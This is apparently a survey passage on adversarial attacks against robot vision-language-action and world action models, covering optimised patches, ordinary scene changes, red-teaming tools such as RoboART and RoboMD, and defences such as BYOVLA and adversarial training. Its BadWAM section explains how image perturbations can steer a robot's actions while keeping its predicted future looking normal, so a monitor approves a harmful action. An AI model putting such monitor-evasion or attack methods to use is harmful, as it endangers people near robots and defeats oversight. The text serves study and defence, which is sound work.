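OAPA's lead over PASA-KV on FastWAM is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage is in transfer, where TAPDreamer's patch had little more effect than a random square. That doesn't contradict TAPDreamer's own results, because its patch stayed at one position in the image and the models it attacked may have shared more of their encoders. The comparison also depends on how well each rival method was adapted to a sheet on the table.

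The position of the patch may also explain why two attacks on Cosmos Policy had such different results. Wu and colleagues optimised a patch directly on Cosmos Policy and pasted it into the fixed camera's image, away from the objects. The policy still completed 89.2% of Long tasks, compared with 96.8% without a patch. OAPA never used Cosmos Policy's gradients, yet its patches under the object reduced success on the same suite to 10%. The attack methods also differ, and OAPA's patch appears in the wrist camera as well as the fixed one. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, patching both cameras changed Cosmos Policy's actions about twice as much as patching the fixed camera alone.

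Wu and colleagues also tried a defence that weakens visual information when it draws unusually strong attention. Applying it to five layers of FastWAM raised success against three fixed patches from 1.3% to 87.5% and left normal success at 93.5%, but applying it to all 30 layers cut normal success to 53%. They did not optimise new patches against the defended model, so an attacker who knew about the defence might get around it.

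### When the predicted future looks normal

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows a weakness in a possible extra safeguard for world action models that predict video, in which a monitor checks the predicted future before the robot moves. The attack slightly changes the whole camera image at each replanning step, using only the model's outputs to search for effective changes. The strongest version reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

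A second version looks for a large change in the actions $a$ but a small change in the predicted future $z$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; D_{\text{act}}(a^\delta,a)-\lambda\,D_{\text{img}}(z^\delta,z)$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the prediction closer to normal but usually makes the attack somewhat less effective. With moderate values, the attack still caused many failures while changing the predicted future less. A monitor that checked only the prediction could therefore approve a harmful action. Li, Yang and Wang do not claim that a physical object could produce these image changes.

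According to *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), most attacks on world models aim to make the predictions less accurate without considering the effect on the systems that use them. A badly wrong video might not change the robot's actions, and an accurate video doesn't guarantee that those actions will be right.

### Tests on real robots

Lu and colleagues tested TAPDreamer on an SO-101 robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. In 50 trials per condition, the attack lowered FastWAM's success rate from 92% to zero and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. They define the attack as replacing pixels in the image and don't describe printing a patch, so these results probably come from a digital overlay. They also tried a white patch of the same size but give no success rate for it.

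Wu and colleagues state that their patch was a digital overlay on the fixed camera's image. With the patch, FastWAM failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm. Both tests show that the attacks work on real camera images and real movements, but neither covered printing, lighting or changes in perspective.

*One Patch, Many Policies* reports that both OAPA patches disrupted a real robot when printed. The main text refers to supplementary material for the details and gives no success rates, number of trials or description of the robot. Without that information, the physical claim cannot be assessed. The most important figure would be the robot's success rate with an ordinary sheet of the same size under the object, because in simulation a square of random colours alone reduced FastWAM's successes by a third.

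## Ordinary distractors and scene changes that were not optimised against gradients

Robot policies often fail without any attack, for instance when someone moves a camera, changes the lighting or leaves extra objects on the table. The damage from an attack is hard to interpret unless we know how much these ordinary changes reduce the same policy's performance.

### What an ordinary change costs

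Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on the LIBERO suites while changing one aspect of the task at a time. For example, they moved the fixed camera, started the arm in a different pose, altered the light or replaced the textures of the room and table. They also changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target. These are the success rates for four of the models:

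| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Light | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Moving the camera lowered π0's success rate more than the patches under the object, which left it at about 25%. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some of the camera moves were large and could put the camera twice as far from the scene or 15 to 75 degrees around it.

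Changes in light and background are a better comparison for patches and textures, because they alter only what the robot sees. They lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT by 5 to 11 percentage points and that of π0 by about 15. Tex3D's recoloured objects lowered the same two models' success rates by about 70 points, so optimisation clearly makes visual changes much more harmful. The original OpenVLA is a poor model for this comparison, because a change of light alone almost stopped it from working.

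Fei and colleagues found that extra objects only slightly reduced the success of several models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target reduced it much more. They conclude that the models partly memorise where objects are. When they changed some instructions to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

A wrist camera makes models more robust to camera changes. After a camera move, the standard version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without a wrist camera. When the group blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. An attack that reaches only the external camera therefore leaves these models with useful information from the wrist camera.

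OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse under pairs of changes than it would have if their effects were independent. For example, if one change preserves 80% of a policy's normal success and another preserves 50%, independent effects would together preserve 40%. An adversarial patch might likewise do more harm in an unfamiliar room than in the standard LIBERO scene, but these experiments did not include patches.

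### Newer models and smaller changes

By late 2026 the best models performed much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates across all the LIBERO-Plus changes of 87.8% for its world action model and 85.7% for π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training.

Such averages can hide a severe weakness to one type of change. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in light, background or sensor noise lowered the model's success rate by less than two points, but moving the camera cut it to 9.8%.

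Training on varied scenes reduces some weaknesses more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from their own scene generator. Success when the camera was moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Tex3D) tested seven VLAs with each change at three strengths. Each figure below comes from 200 simulated attempts.

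| Change, from mild to strong | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92.5% |
| Shape covering 10, 20 or 40% of the image | 62 / 45 / 21.5% | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5% |
| Camera shifted by up to 5, 10 or 15° and 1, 3 or 5 cm | 68.5 / 46 / 31.5% | 58.5 / 43 / 29.5% |
| Brightness | 74 / 75 / 74.5% | 68.5 / 67 / 65% |
| 1, 3 or 5 added objects | 75.5 / 82 / 93% | 64.5 / 61 / 64% |
| Friction and mass changed by a factor of up to 1.25, 1.5 or 2 | 66.5 / 70.5 / 71% | 60 / 60.5 / 63% |

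The drop from the first row to the others is suspicious. Even light JPEG compression, which a person would hardly see, lowered π0.5 from 97% to 74.5%, yet five extra objects lowered it only to 93%. Some other difference between the changed and unchanged runs may account for much of the loss. Comparing mild with strong changes is safer. It shows that covering the image or moving the camera does more harm as the change gets stronger, whereas brightness hardly matters.

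Stronger changes to friction and mass made no clear difference either. In these tasks, small errors in what the robot sees evidently matter more than whether an object is moderately slippery or heavy.

All these results come from simulation. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance in simulation correlated strongly with performance on real robots. Its benchmark has 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, including distractors, lighting and camera position.

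### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Testing every change on a real robot is slow. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead edit photographs of the workspace and estimate how often the policy would fail there. Their method, RoboART, works in four steps:

1. A person lists possible changes, such as blue light or a rubbish bin beside the table.
2. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary attempts to show each change. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model keeps the best one or rejects them all.
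3. The policy's encoder turns each edited image into a vector $\phi(o)$.
4. The program measures how far this vector is from those of the most similar training images.

The distance is the average cosine distance to the $k$ nearest training images:

$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

An image counts as anomalous if $s(o)$ exceeds a threshold. The group sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images counted as anomalous equals the policy's normal failure rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalous. If 90% of images count as anomalous after a change, RoboART predicts 10% success. The method needs the policy's internal vectors but no gradients.

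Majumdar and colleagues compared these predictions with more than 500 grasping trials on a real arm. They tested two diffusion policies under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions.

| Policy | Rank correlation between predicted and real success | Average error |
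|---|---|---|
| Diffusion combined with a motion planner | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Standard diffusion | 0.7 | 19 points |

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby would. Changing the height by a few centimetres lowered the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

The group says that both errors are roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That is fair for the first policy but generous for the second, because chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The program also used a different $k$ and a different number of training images for each policy. If the group chose these after seeing the robot results, the accuracy would look better than it should.

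RoboART can rank only visible changes that someone has thought of, so it would miss the lead balls inside AdvGrasp's printed cans. Its lighting edits leave the shadows unchanged. The program edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may look different in each.

The group used the predictions to choose new training data. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions and fine-tuned the first policy on a mixture of old and new data. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other light and table colours. They did not compare this with the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is uncertain how much the predictions themselves helped.

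### A learned search for bad scenes

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second policy to look for scenes in which the robot's policy fails. The second policy learns by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and treats the robot's policy as a black box.

In the simpler version, the searcher chooses from a list of possible changes. It might turn the table black, halve the light and then resize the table. It gets a reward when the robot fails and a penalty when the robot succeeds.

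The other version tries to cover changes that aren't on the list. Sagar and colleagues first record successes and failures in a limited set of scenes. They train a network to turn each scene's image and description into 512 numbers, so that scenes with the same outcome lie close together. The searcher then moves through this space. At each step, the program finds the recorded scene nearest to the searcher's proposal $a$ and uses its outcome to calculate the reward:

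$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{K_f}{d+1}-5\,n(a) & \text{if the robot failed}\\[2ex]-\dfrac{K_s}{h\,(d+1)} & \text{if it succeeded}\end{cases}$$

Here $K_f$ and $K_s$ are constants, $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ grows with the distance from recorded scenes, and $n(a)$ counts immediate repetitions. The reward favours failures close to recorded scenes and discourages the searcher from proposing the same one repeatedly.

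This saves robot time because the search needs no new attempts, but it also means that the search never tests whether an unfamiliar scene causes a failure. It extrapolates from scenes that people chose because they already suspected those scenes would cause failures.

The main test measured how well RoboMD ranks scenes by risk, not how often its chosen scenes make a robot fail. Given 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier in 76 to 84% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4o averaged 54% after seeing five examples, little better than guessing. On 21 unfamiliar changes in simulation, RoboMD's accuracy was 61% to 80%.

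On a real UR5e arm, it correctly ranked four objects by risk, including a piece of bread it had not been trained on. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

Sagar and colleagues also used the ranking to choose training data for a cube-lifting policy. Training on 1.3 gigabytes of selected failures raised accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, while training on all known failures (9 gigabytes) gave 85.5%. The RoboART experiment lacks this kind of comparison. However, Sagar and colleagues describe the larger set as "randomly selected" in the text and as "all failures" in the results table.

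### Removing distractors while the robot works

In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) leave the policy unchanged and edit its camera images. Their method, BYOVLA, first uses GPT-4o to identify objects and background areas that don't matter for the task, then uses a segmentation model to find the corresponding pixels.

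BYOVLA doesn't remove everything on that list. It blurs one irrelevant object at a time and measures how much the predicted hand movement changes:

$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\|a_t^k-\tilde a_t^k\|$$

where $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the movements before and after blurring region $r$, $T$ is the length of the action sequence and $K$ is the number of samples. If the average change is at least 2 millimetres, an image editor paints the object out. For backgrounds, the program adds noise instead of blur, uses a threshold of 1 millimetre and recolours the area.

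In robot tests in a toy kitchen, a policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts without distractors. Adding five irrelevant objects, including an orange and a doughnut, lowered its success by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to about the original level over 30 trials. Painting out every irrelevant object did not restore Octo's performance. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes were themselves cluttered, so a heavily edited image differed more from them than a cluttered one did.

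OpenVLA put an aubergine in a pot in every trial, but adding seven objects to the scene again lowered its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points, but so did painting out everything. With 15 trials per condition, this is a gain of three or four successes and could be due to chance.

The GPT-4o query at the start took up to three seconds. The remaining steps took about two seconds with Octo, which normally chooses actions 13 times a second. Running them for every decision would make the robot impractically slow, so the group usually tested for sensitivity only once, at the start. Repeating the test at every step did not help in these static scenes, but it might be necessary if people or objects moved.

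BYOVLA should in principle remove some adversarial patches, since a printed square on the table is irrelevant to the task and blurring it would change the robot's actions. Hancock and colleagues didn't test this. BYOVLA would not remove an adversarial texture from the target, because the target is relevant to the task. An attacker could also try to design a patch that GPT-4o would miss, as it missed some ordinary saucepan lids.

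### Where accident ends and attack begins

Hancock and colleagues say that their distractors are "not adversarial in nature" because the objects came from a standard set. But the researchers also chose distractions that were realistic and weakened the policies. If an adversarial object is one that somebody selected to make a policy fail, their orange comes close. A cook could leave the same orange on the counter by accident. The two cases differ in how the orange got there, which the robot's camera can't show.

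An attacker can search for a disruptive ordinary object or scene change without gradients or a printer, and may not even need access to the robot. In LIBERO-Plus, unfamiliar starting poses lowered the scores of all ten models by at least 44 points, and camera moves lowered the scores of nine by at least 37. Someone who knew only that a robot used a VLA could reasonably guess that moving its camera would disrupt it. Patches, by contrast, often transferred poorly between models.

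Ordinary changes, however, usually cause failures less reliably than optimised ones. For example, the random square under the object did less damage than the optimised patches. Table height is an exception, with task success near 10%. But as with the CrashShapes, if a search reports only its worst result, that result may be due to chance rather than a weakness, so an attacker would need to repeat the trials.

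Evidence on which changes people notice is hard to find, and the main experiments in *RoboMD* and *Predictive Red Teaming* don't measure this. Blue light is obvious to anyone in the room, but a table raised by a few centimetres probably isn't. An orange on a kitchen counter would attract less suspicion than a sheet of bright, irregular colours. An ordinary object could therefore be the less conspicuous attack even though it changes the image more.

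An attacker who wants a particular result has more reason to optimise. TRACO's printed patch sometimes made a robot pick up the wrong object, chosen by the attacker, which would not be expected from a knocked camera. If the aim is only to make the robot fail, a fair test would allow the same number of trials for optimising a patch as for trying ordinary objects in the same place, then compare the best of each on fresh attempts.

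## Training against adversaries: competing robots, hard objects and human disturbance

An adversary can also help to train a robot. It might shake an object the robot has just picked up, set tasks the robot can't yet do, or add patches to the training images, so that the robot learns from failures that ordinary data rarely contains. Fine-tuning on CrashShapes works this way too, but the search for failures ends before training begins, whereas in several methods below the adversary and the robot learn together.

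### An arm that shakes or snatches the object

A robot that learns to grasp from its own attempts needs a way to detect which ones worked. A force sensor in the gripper can detect that the robot is holding something, but by that measure a toy dangling by one corner is a success. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, used an adversary to tell firm grasps from weak ones. One arm of a two-armed Baxter robot picks up an object, and the adversary then tries to dislodge it, either by shaking that arm or by pulling the object away with the other.

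The grasping network looks at a small patch of the camera image and estimates how likely a grasp at its centre is to succeed at each of 18 angles. The adversary's network receives the patch that the robot chose, rotated to match the grasp. It estimates the chance that each of 15 shakes or 36 snatches would dislodge the object. The two networks have opposing goals:

$$\min_{W^p}\Big(L^p(u^p)-\alpha\min_{W^a}L^a(u^a)\Big)$$

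$W^p$ and $W^a$ are the weights of the grasping network and the adversary, and $u^p$ and $u^a$ are their actions. $L^p$ is 0 if the grasp succeeds and 1 if it fails. $L^a$ is 0 if the adversary dislodges the object and 1 if it doesn't. The inner minimisation trains the adversary to dislodge the object, and the minus sign rewards the grasping network for grasps that withstand the adversary.

In practice, the adversary changes the labels from which the grasping network learns:

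$$y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grasp failed}\\ 1-\alpha\max_{u}\Phi^a(s_+,u) & \text{if it succeeded}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi^a(s_+,u)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that action $u$ will dislodge the object, given the image $s_+$ of the grasped part. If $\alpha=1$ and the best shake has an estimated 70% chance of dislodging the object, a successful lift gets a label of 0.3 instead of the 1 it would get without the adversary.

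The grasping network started with 40,000 attempts from earlier work. The robot then made about 9,000 attempts in three rounds against the shaking adversary and 2,000 in two rounds against the snatching one, and both networks were retrained after each round. In the shaking rounds, the robot picked up the object about 2,400 times, and the adversary dislodged it 500 times. In the snatching rounds, the robot picked it up 700 times, and the adversary dislodged it 200 times.

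Pinto and colleagues tested the results on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten attempts each. The weak grip used 7 newtons, as in training. The strong grip used up to 35 newtons, rubber on the fingers and ten times as many candidate positions.

| Training | Weak grip | Strong grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The network that faced both adversaries did better with slightly less data. It learned from about 51,000 ordinary and adversarial attempts, while the network without an adversary learned from 56,000 ordinary ones. The group also points out that 6,000 attempts with shaking raised success to 52%, while 16,000 extra ordinary attempts gave only 47%, but a difference of five grasps in 100 is too small to support the comparison. The 18-point gain after both adversaries is more convincing, especially as the test only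 required the robot to lift the object, not to withstand shaking.

The experiments lack a control with random shakes throughout training. Random shaking would also expose weak grasps, so it's unclear how much the robot gained from an adversary that learned where to attack.

Training couldn't fix every failure. The robot never lifted a ring-shaped toy with the weak grip, whichever network it used, but it lifted the toy every time with the strong grip, even without adversarial training.

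Later work changed the opponent or the task. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), a person tries to make the grasp fail. In a user study, the robot learned more robust grasps this way than it did alone. *GraspARL* (2022) uses adversarial training to teach a robot to grasp moving objects.

### Hard objects in the training set

A simpler approach is to train on objects already known to be difficult. Mahler, Matl and colleagues (2017) adapted GQ-CNN to a suction cup in *Dex-Net 3.0*. The cup needs a smooth enough surface to form a seal, and their five "adversarial" objects were 3D-printed shapes with few places where it could do so.

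They trained one network on about 1,500 varied objects, including the five adversarial ones, and another on the adversarial objects alone. A third planner used no learning and looked for flat areas near the object's centre. The real robot made 125 attempts per planner on each group of ordinary objects and 100 on the adversarial ones.

| Planner | Simple boxes and cylinders | Typical household objects | Five adversarial objects |
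|---|---|---|---|
| General network | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| Network trained only on the adversarial objects | 77% | 67% | 81% |
| Flat areas near the centre | 94% | 86% | 62% |

The specialised network did much better on the adversarial objects, but it had trained on those same five shapes. It may have learned where the cup seals on each of them without learning anything about difficult shapes in general. On other objects it did 21 and 15 points worse than the general network. To test whether it could generalise, the group would have had to train it on some hard shapes and test it on others.

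The general network's training data also included all five shapes. If every object appeared equally often, the five together made up only about one training example in 300, so fitting them closely would have done little to reduce the training loss.

The objects were not especially hard to hold. When Mahler and colleagues gave the robot exact 3D models and aligned each object by hand, grasps calculated from mechanics succeeded 92% of the time. Most of the general network's failures therefore came from choosing poor grasps, partly because the depth camera couldn't resolve the fine geometry that breaks a seal.

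### Deforming ordinary objects

Policies trained on more varied shapes have a better chance of generalising. Chen, Van Wyk and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered hand on varied shapes in *Learning Robust Real-World Dexterous Grasping Policies via Implicit Shape Augmentation* (a different Chen from those behind Tex3D and the diffusion-policy attack). They started with 200 human grasps on 20 household objects and used a generative model to make 200 random deformations of each object.

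A deformed object also needs a new grasp. The generative model records where each point on the surface moves, so the program can shift the hand with the nearby surface. It then tries small changes to the hand's pose in a physics simulator and keeps only grasps that work under ten random settings of mass and friction.

In simulation, training on these extra shapes raised success from 56% to 74% on 200 cans, bottles, mugs and bowls, and from 51% to 70% on 200 scanned everyday objects. None of these objects appeared in training, so the test measures generalisation, unlike the Dex-Net 3.0 test. A real hand succeeded in 87 of 110 attempts (79%) on 22 unfamiliar objects, but the group did not include a version trained without the extra shapes in this test.

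The deformations were random, so no adversary was involved. Chen and colleagues suggest for future work a second network that learns to make shapes on which the policy is likely to fail. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, had already done something similar for grasping. In outline, their method solves

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[\text{cost}(\pi,e)\big]$$

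where $P$ is the original collection of training objects and $Q$ is a harder one. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much $P$ must change to become $Q$, and $\rho$ limits that change. A generative model describes each shape with a short list of numbers, and the program adjusts those numbers by gradient ascent to increase the policy's cost. It then trains the policy on the resulting shapes. On a real robot, this gave better grasping than domain randomisation, which varies the training conditions at random. Goel later used CrashGen for the same purpose.

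### A rival robot that sets tasks

An adversary can also choose the robot's task instead of altering the objects. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained two robot policies, Alice and Bob, in simulation. Alice moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and tries to reproduce Alice's.

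Alice gets 5 points if Bob fails and none if he succeeds. She also gets 1 point for setting a valid goal, which requires her to move at least one object without dropping any off the table, and loses 3 points if she leaves an object outside the permitted area. Bob gets 1 point for each object he puts in the right place, but loses that point if he moves the object away again. He gets 5 more points when every object is in place.

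Alice has to reach each goal herself, with the same type of arm and from the same starting arrangement as Bob, so she can't win by asking for something impossible, such as a block floating in the air. Every goal therefore has at least one solution, although Alice may have found it by accident and Bob may not be able to repeat it reliably.

When Bob fails, he also learns to imitate Alice's movements. The imitation loss has half the weight of the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Bob failed every test task without imitation, but with it he learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks, although none of these tasks was explicitly part of his training. Policies trained directly on the tasks never learned to pick up or stack blocks, even with hand-designed sequences from easy to hard.

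Plappert and colleagues then trained Bob with up to ten objects of varied shapes. Bob could set a table and solve simple puzzles with unfamiliar objects, but often failed to stack more than three blocks in order. All of this took place in simulation, where a program can easily restore the starting arrangement for Bob after each of Alice's turns. On a real table, someone would have to put the objects back.

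### A person who disturbs the demonstrations

Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of recovery, because people usually complete the task without interruption. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) added a second person to the recording sessions. While one person operated the robot remotely, the other moved or turned the object when the gripper came within 15 centimetres of it. The second person also moved the container and sometimes changed the instruction after the robot had picked something up.

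The group used these recordings to fine-tune π0 on a real robot that had to put a named fruit on a named plate. They compared it with a version trained on ordinary demonstrations, with ten attempts per task:

| Training data | Undisturbed test, pick / place | Disturbed test, pick / place |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary data | 50 / 45% | 0 / 0% |
| 20% of the disturbed data | 50 / 75% | 58 / 75% |
| 50% of the disturbed data | 83 / 75% | 63 / 75% |
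| All disturbed data | 90 / 87.5% | 83 / 94% |

Training on a fifth of the disturbed data gave an average success rate of 65%, compared with 24% for training on all the ordinary data. The saving in labour was smaller than five to one, because recording the disturbed data took a second person. The full sets were similar in size, at about 96,000 and 90,000 frames, and took 73 and 70 minutes to record and label. Counting the second person's time, the disturbed set needed about 127 person-minutes, so a fifth of it would need about 25.

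The demonstrations also differed in more than disturbance. The ordinary ones kept the fruit near the middle of a table of fixed height, while the disturbed ones covered the whole table and several heights. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations picked up the fruit in all ten attempts when it was near the middle and the table was at its usual height, but always failed when the fruit was anywhere else. Undisturbed demonstrations with the same range of positions and heights might have closed much of the gap, but Huang and colleagues did not collect any.

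Varied positions alone would be less likely to teach recovery. In one example, the robot closed its gripper on nothing, adjusted its position and tried again. The group attributes this partly to the operator's own misses, which the disturbances made unavoidable and which gave the robot examples of trying again. They don't report how often the robot recovered this way.

Disturbed data may also be too varied for a small model. When the group tried the method on ACT, a smaller, single-task policy, the robot's movements oscillated during grasping if the object's height varied.

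### Patches in the training images

In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to resist printed-style patches. Like UPA-RFAS, their attack, EDPA, disrupts the image features and their match with the instruction. The defence retrains only the image encoder and leaves the language model that chooses the actions unchanged.

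With $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $x$ for a clean image and $\tilde x$ for the same image with a patch, the training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|^2+\tfrac12\|E(\tilde x)-E_0(x)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second pulls the features of patched images towards those clean features. The program updates the patch against the current encoder throughout training, so the encoder is trained on patches at every stage of optimisation.

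Xu and colleagues tested the result in simulation with patches covering 5% of the image. They included two attacks from the 2024 study of OpenVLA that the defence had not trained on: UADA and the attack on the direction of movement. These success rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites:

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random | 53% | 73% |
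| EDPA, used in training | 0% | 34% |
| UADA, not used in training | 3% | 22% |
| Direction of movement, not used in training | 3% | 39% |

Random patches no longer did measurable harm, and success without a patch fell by only one or two points. The defence also helped against both unfamiliar attacks, though less against UADA. An optimised patch still made most tasks fail. On the Long suite, success stayed between 3% and 13% under the three attacks.

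The paper's main text doesn't say whether the group optimised new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused patches made for the original, an attacker with access to the new encoder could probably do more damage than these figures suggest.

### When the adversary is too strong

A robot can't learn from an adversary that always wins. In the shaking game with $\alpha=1$, suppose the adversary predicts at least a 95% chance of dislodging the object from every grasp. All successful grasps get labels of at most 0.05, almost the same as complete misses, so the network can't learn which grasps were better. With $\alpha=0.5$, every successful grasp would get a label of at least 0.5.

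The strength of the disturbance also has to suit the gripper. Pinto and colleagues weakened the grip during training to help the adversary, but they limited the shaking to two cycles a second with an amplitude of 25 millimetres. For a smooth back-and-forth motion, the peak acceleration is

$$A(2\pi f)^2 = 0.025\times(4\pi)^2 \approx 3.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or about 40% of gravity. A vertical shake therefore raises the grip force needed by about 40%, which dislodges a marginal grasp but not a firm one.

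The danger with shapes is that training may include objects no gripper could hold. Ren and Majumdar's limit keeps the shapes realistic, but a realistic object can still be too wide or too slippery to grasp. Chen and colleagues' method checks for this more directly, using simulation to add a shape to the training data only with a grasp that has worked. However, this check can discard graspable shapes if the program fails to find a grasp for them.

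Patches raise the same problem when they cover the object the robot needs. If a patch hides a mug, for example, the defence trains the encoder to produce the mug's features from an image that doesn't show it, so the encoder can only guess. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder, because their training images aren't labelled with object locations.

### When the policy learns only the adversary's habits

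A policy can also overfit to one opponent. If Alice keeps setting stacking tasks, Bob may forget how to push. To prevent this, each plays an older version of the other in 20% of games. Xu and colleagues similarly restart their patch from random colours every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore just one pattern.

Neither measure helps with disturbances that the adversary never produces. The random deformations in Chen and colleagues' training data changed the objects' shapes much more than their sizes. When the group tested household objects stretched or shrunk to very different sizes, the extra training shapes left success unchanged at 74%. After the group scaled the same objects back to roughly their original size, the extra shapes raised success from 75% to 81%.

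Most of the disturbed tests in *Adversarial Data Collection* used the same kinds of interference as the training data. In one test, the group introduced a new kind by replacing the image from one of the robot's cameras with a blank one. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations still succeeded in 55% of attempts on average, while the ordinary policy always failed. The second person's interference during training had produced many frames in which something blocked the view of the fruit.
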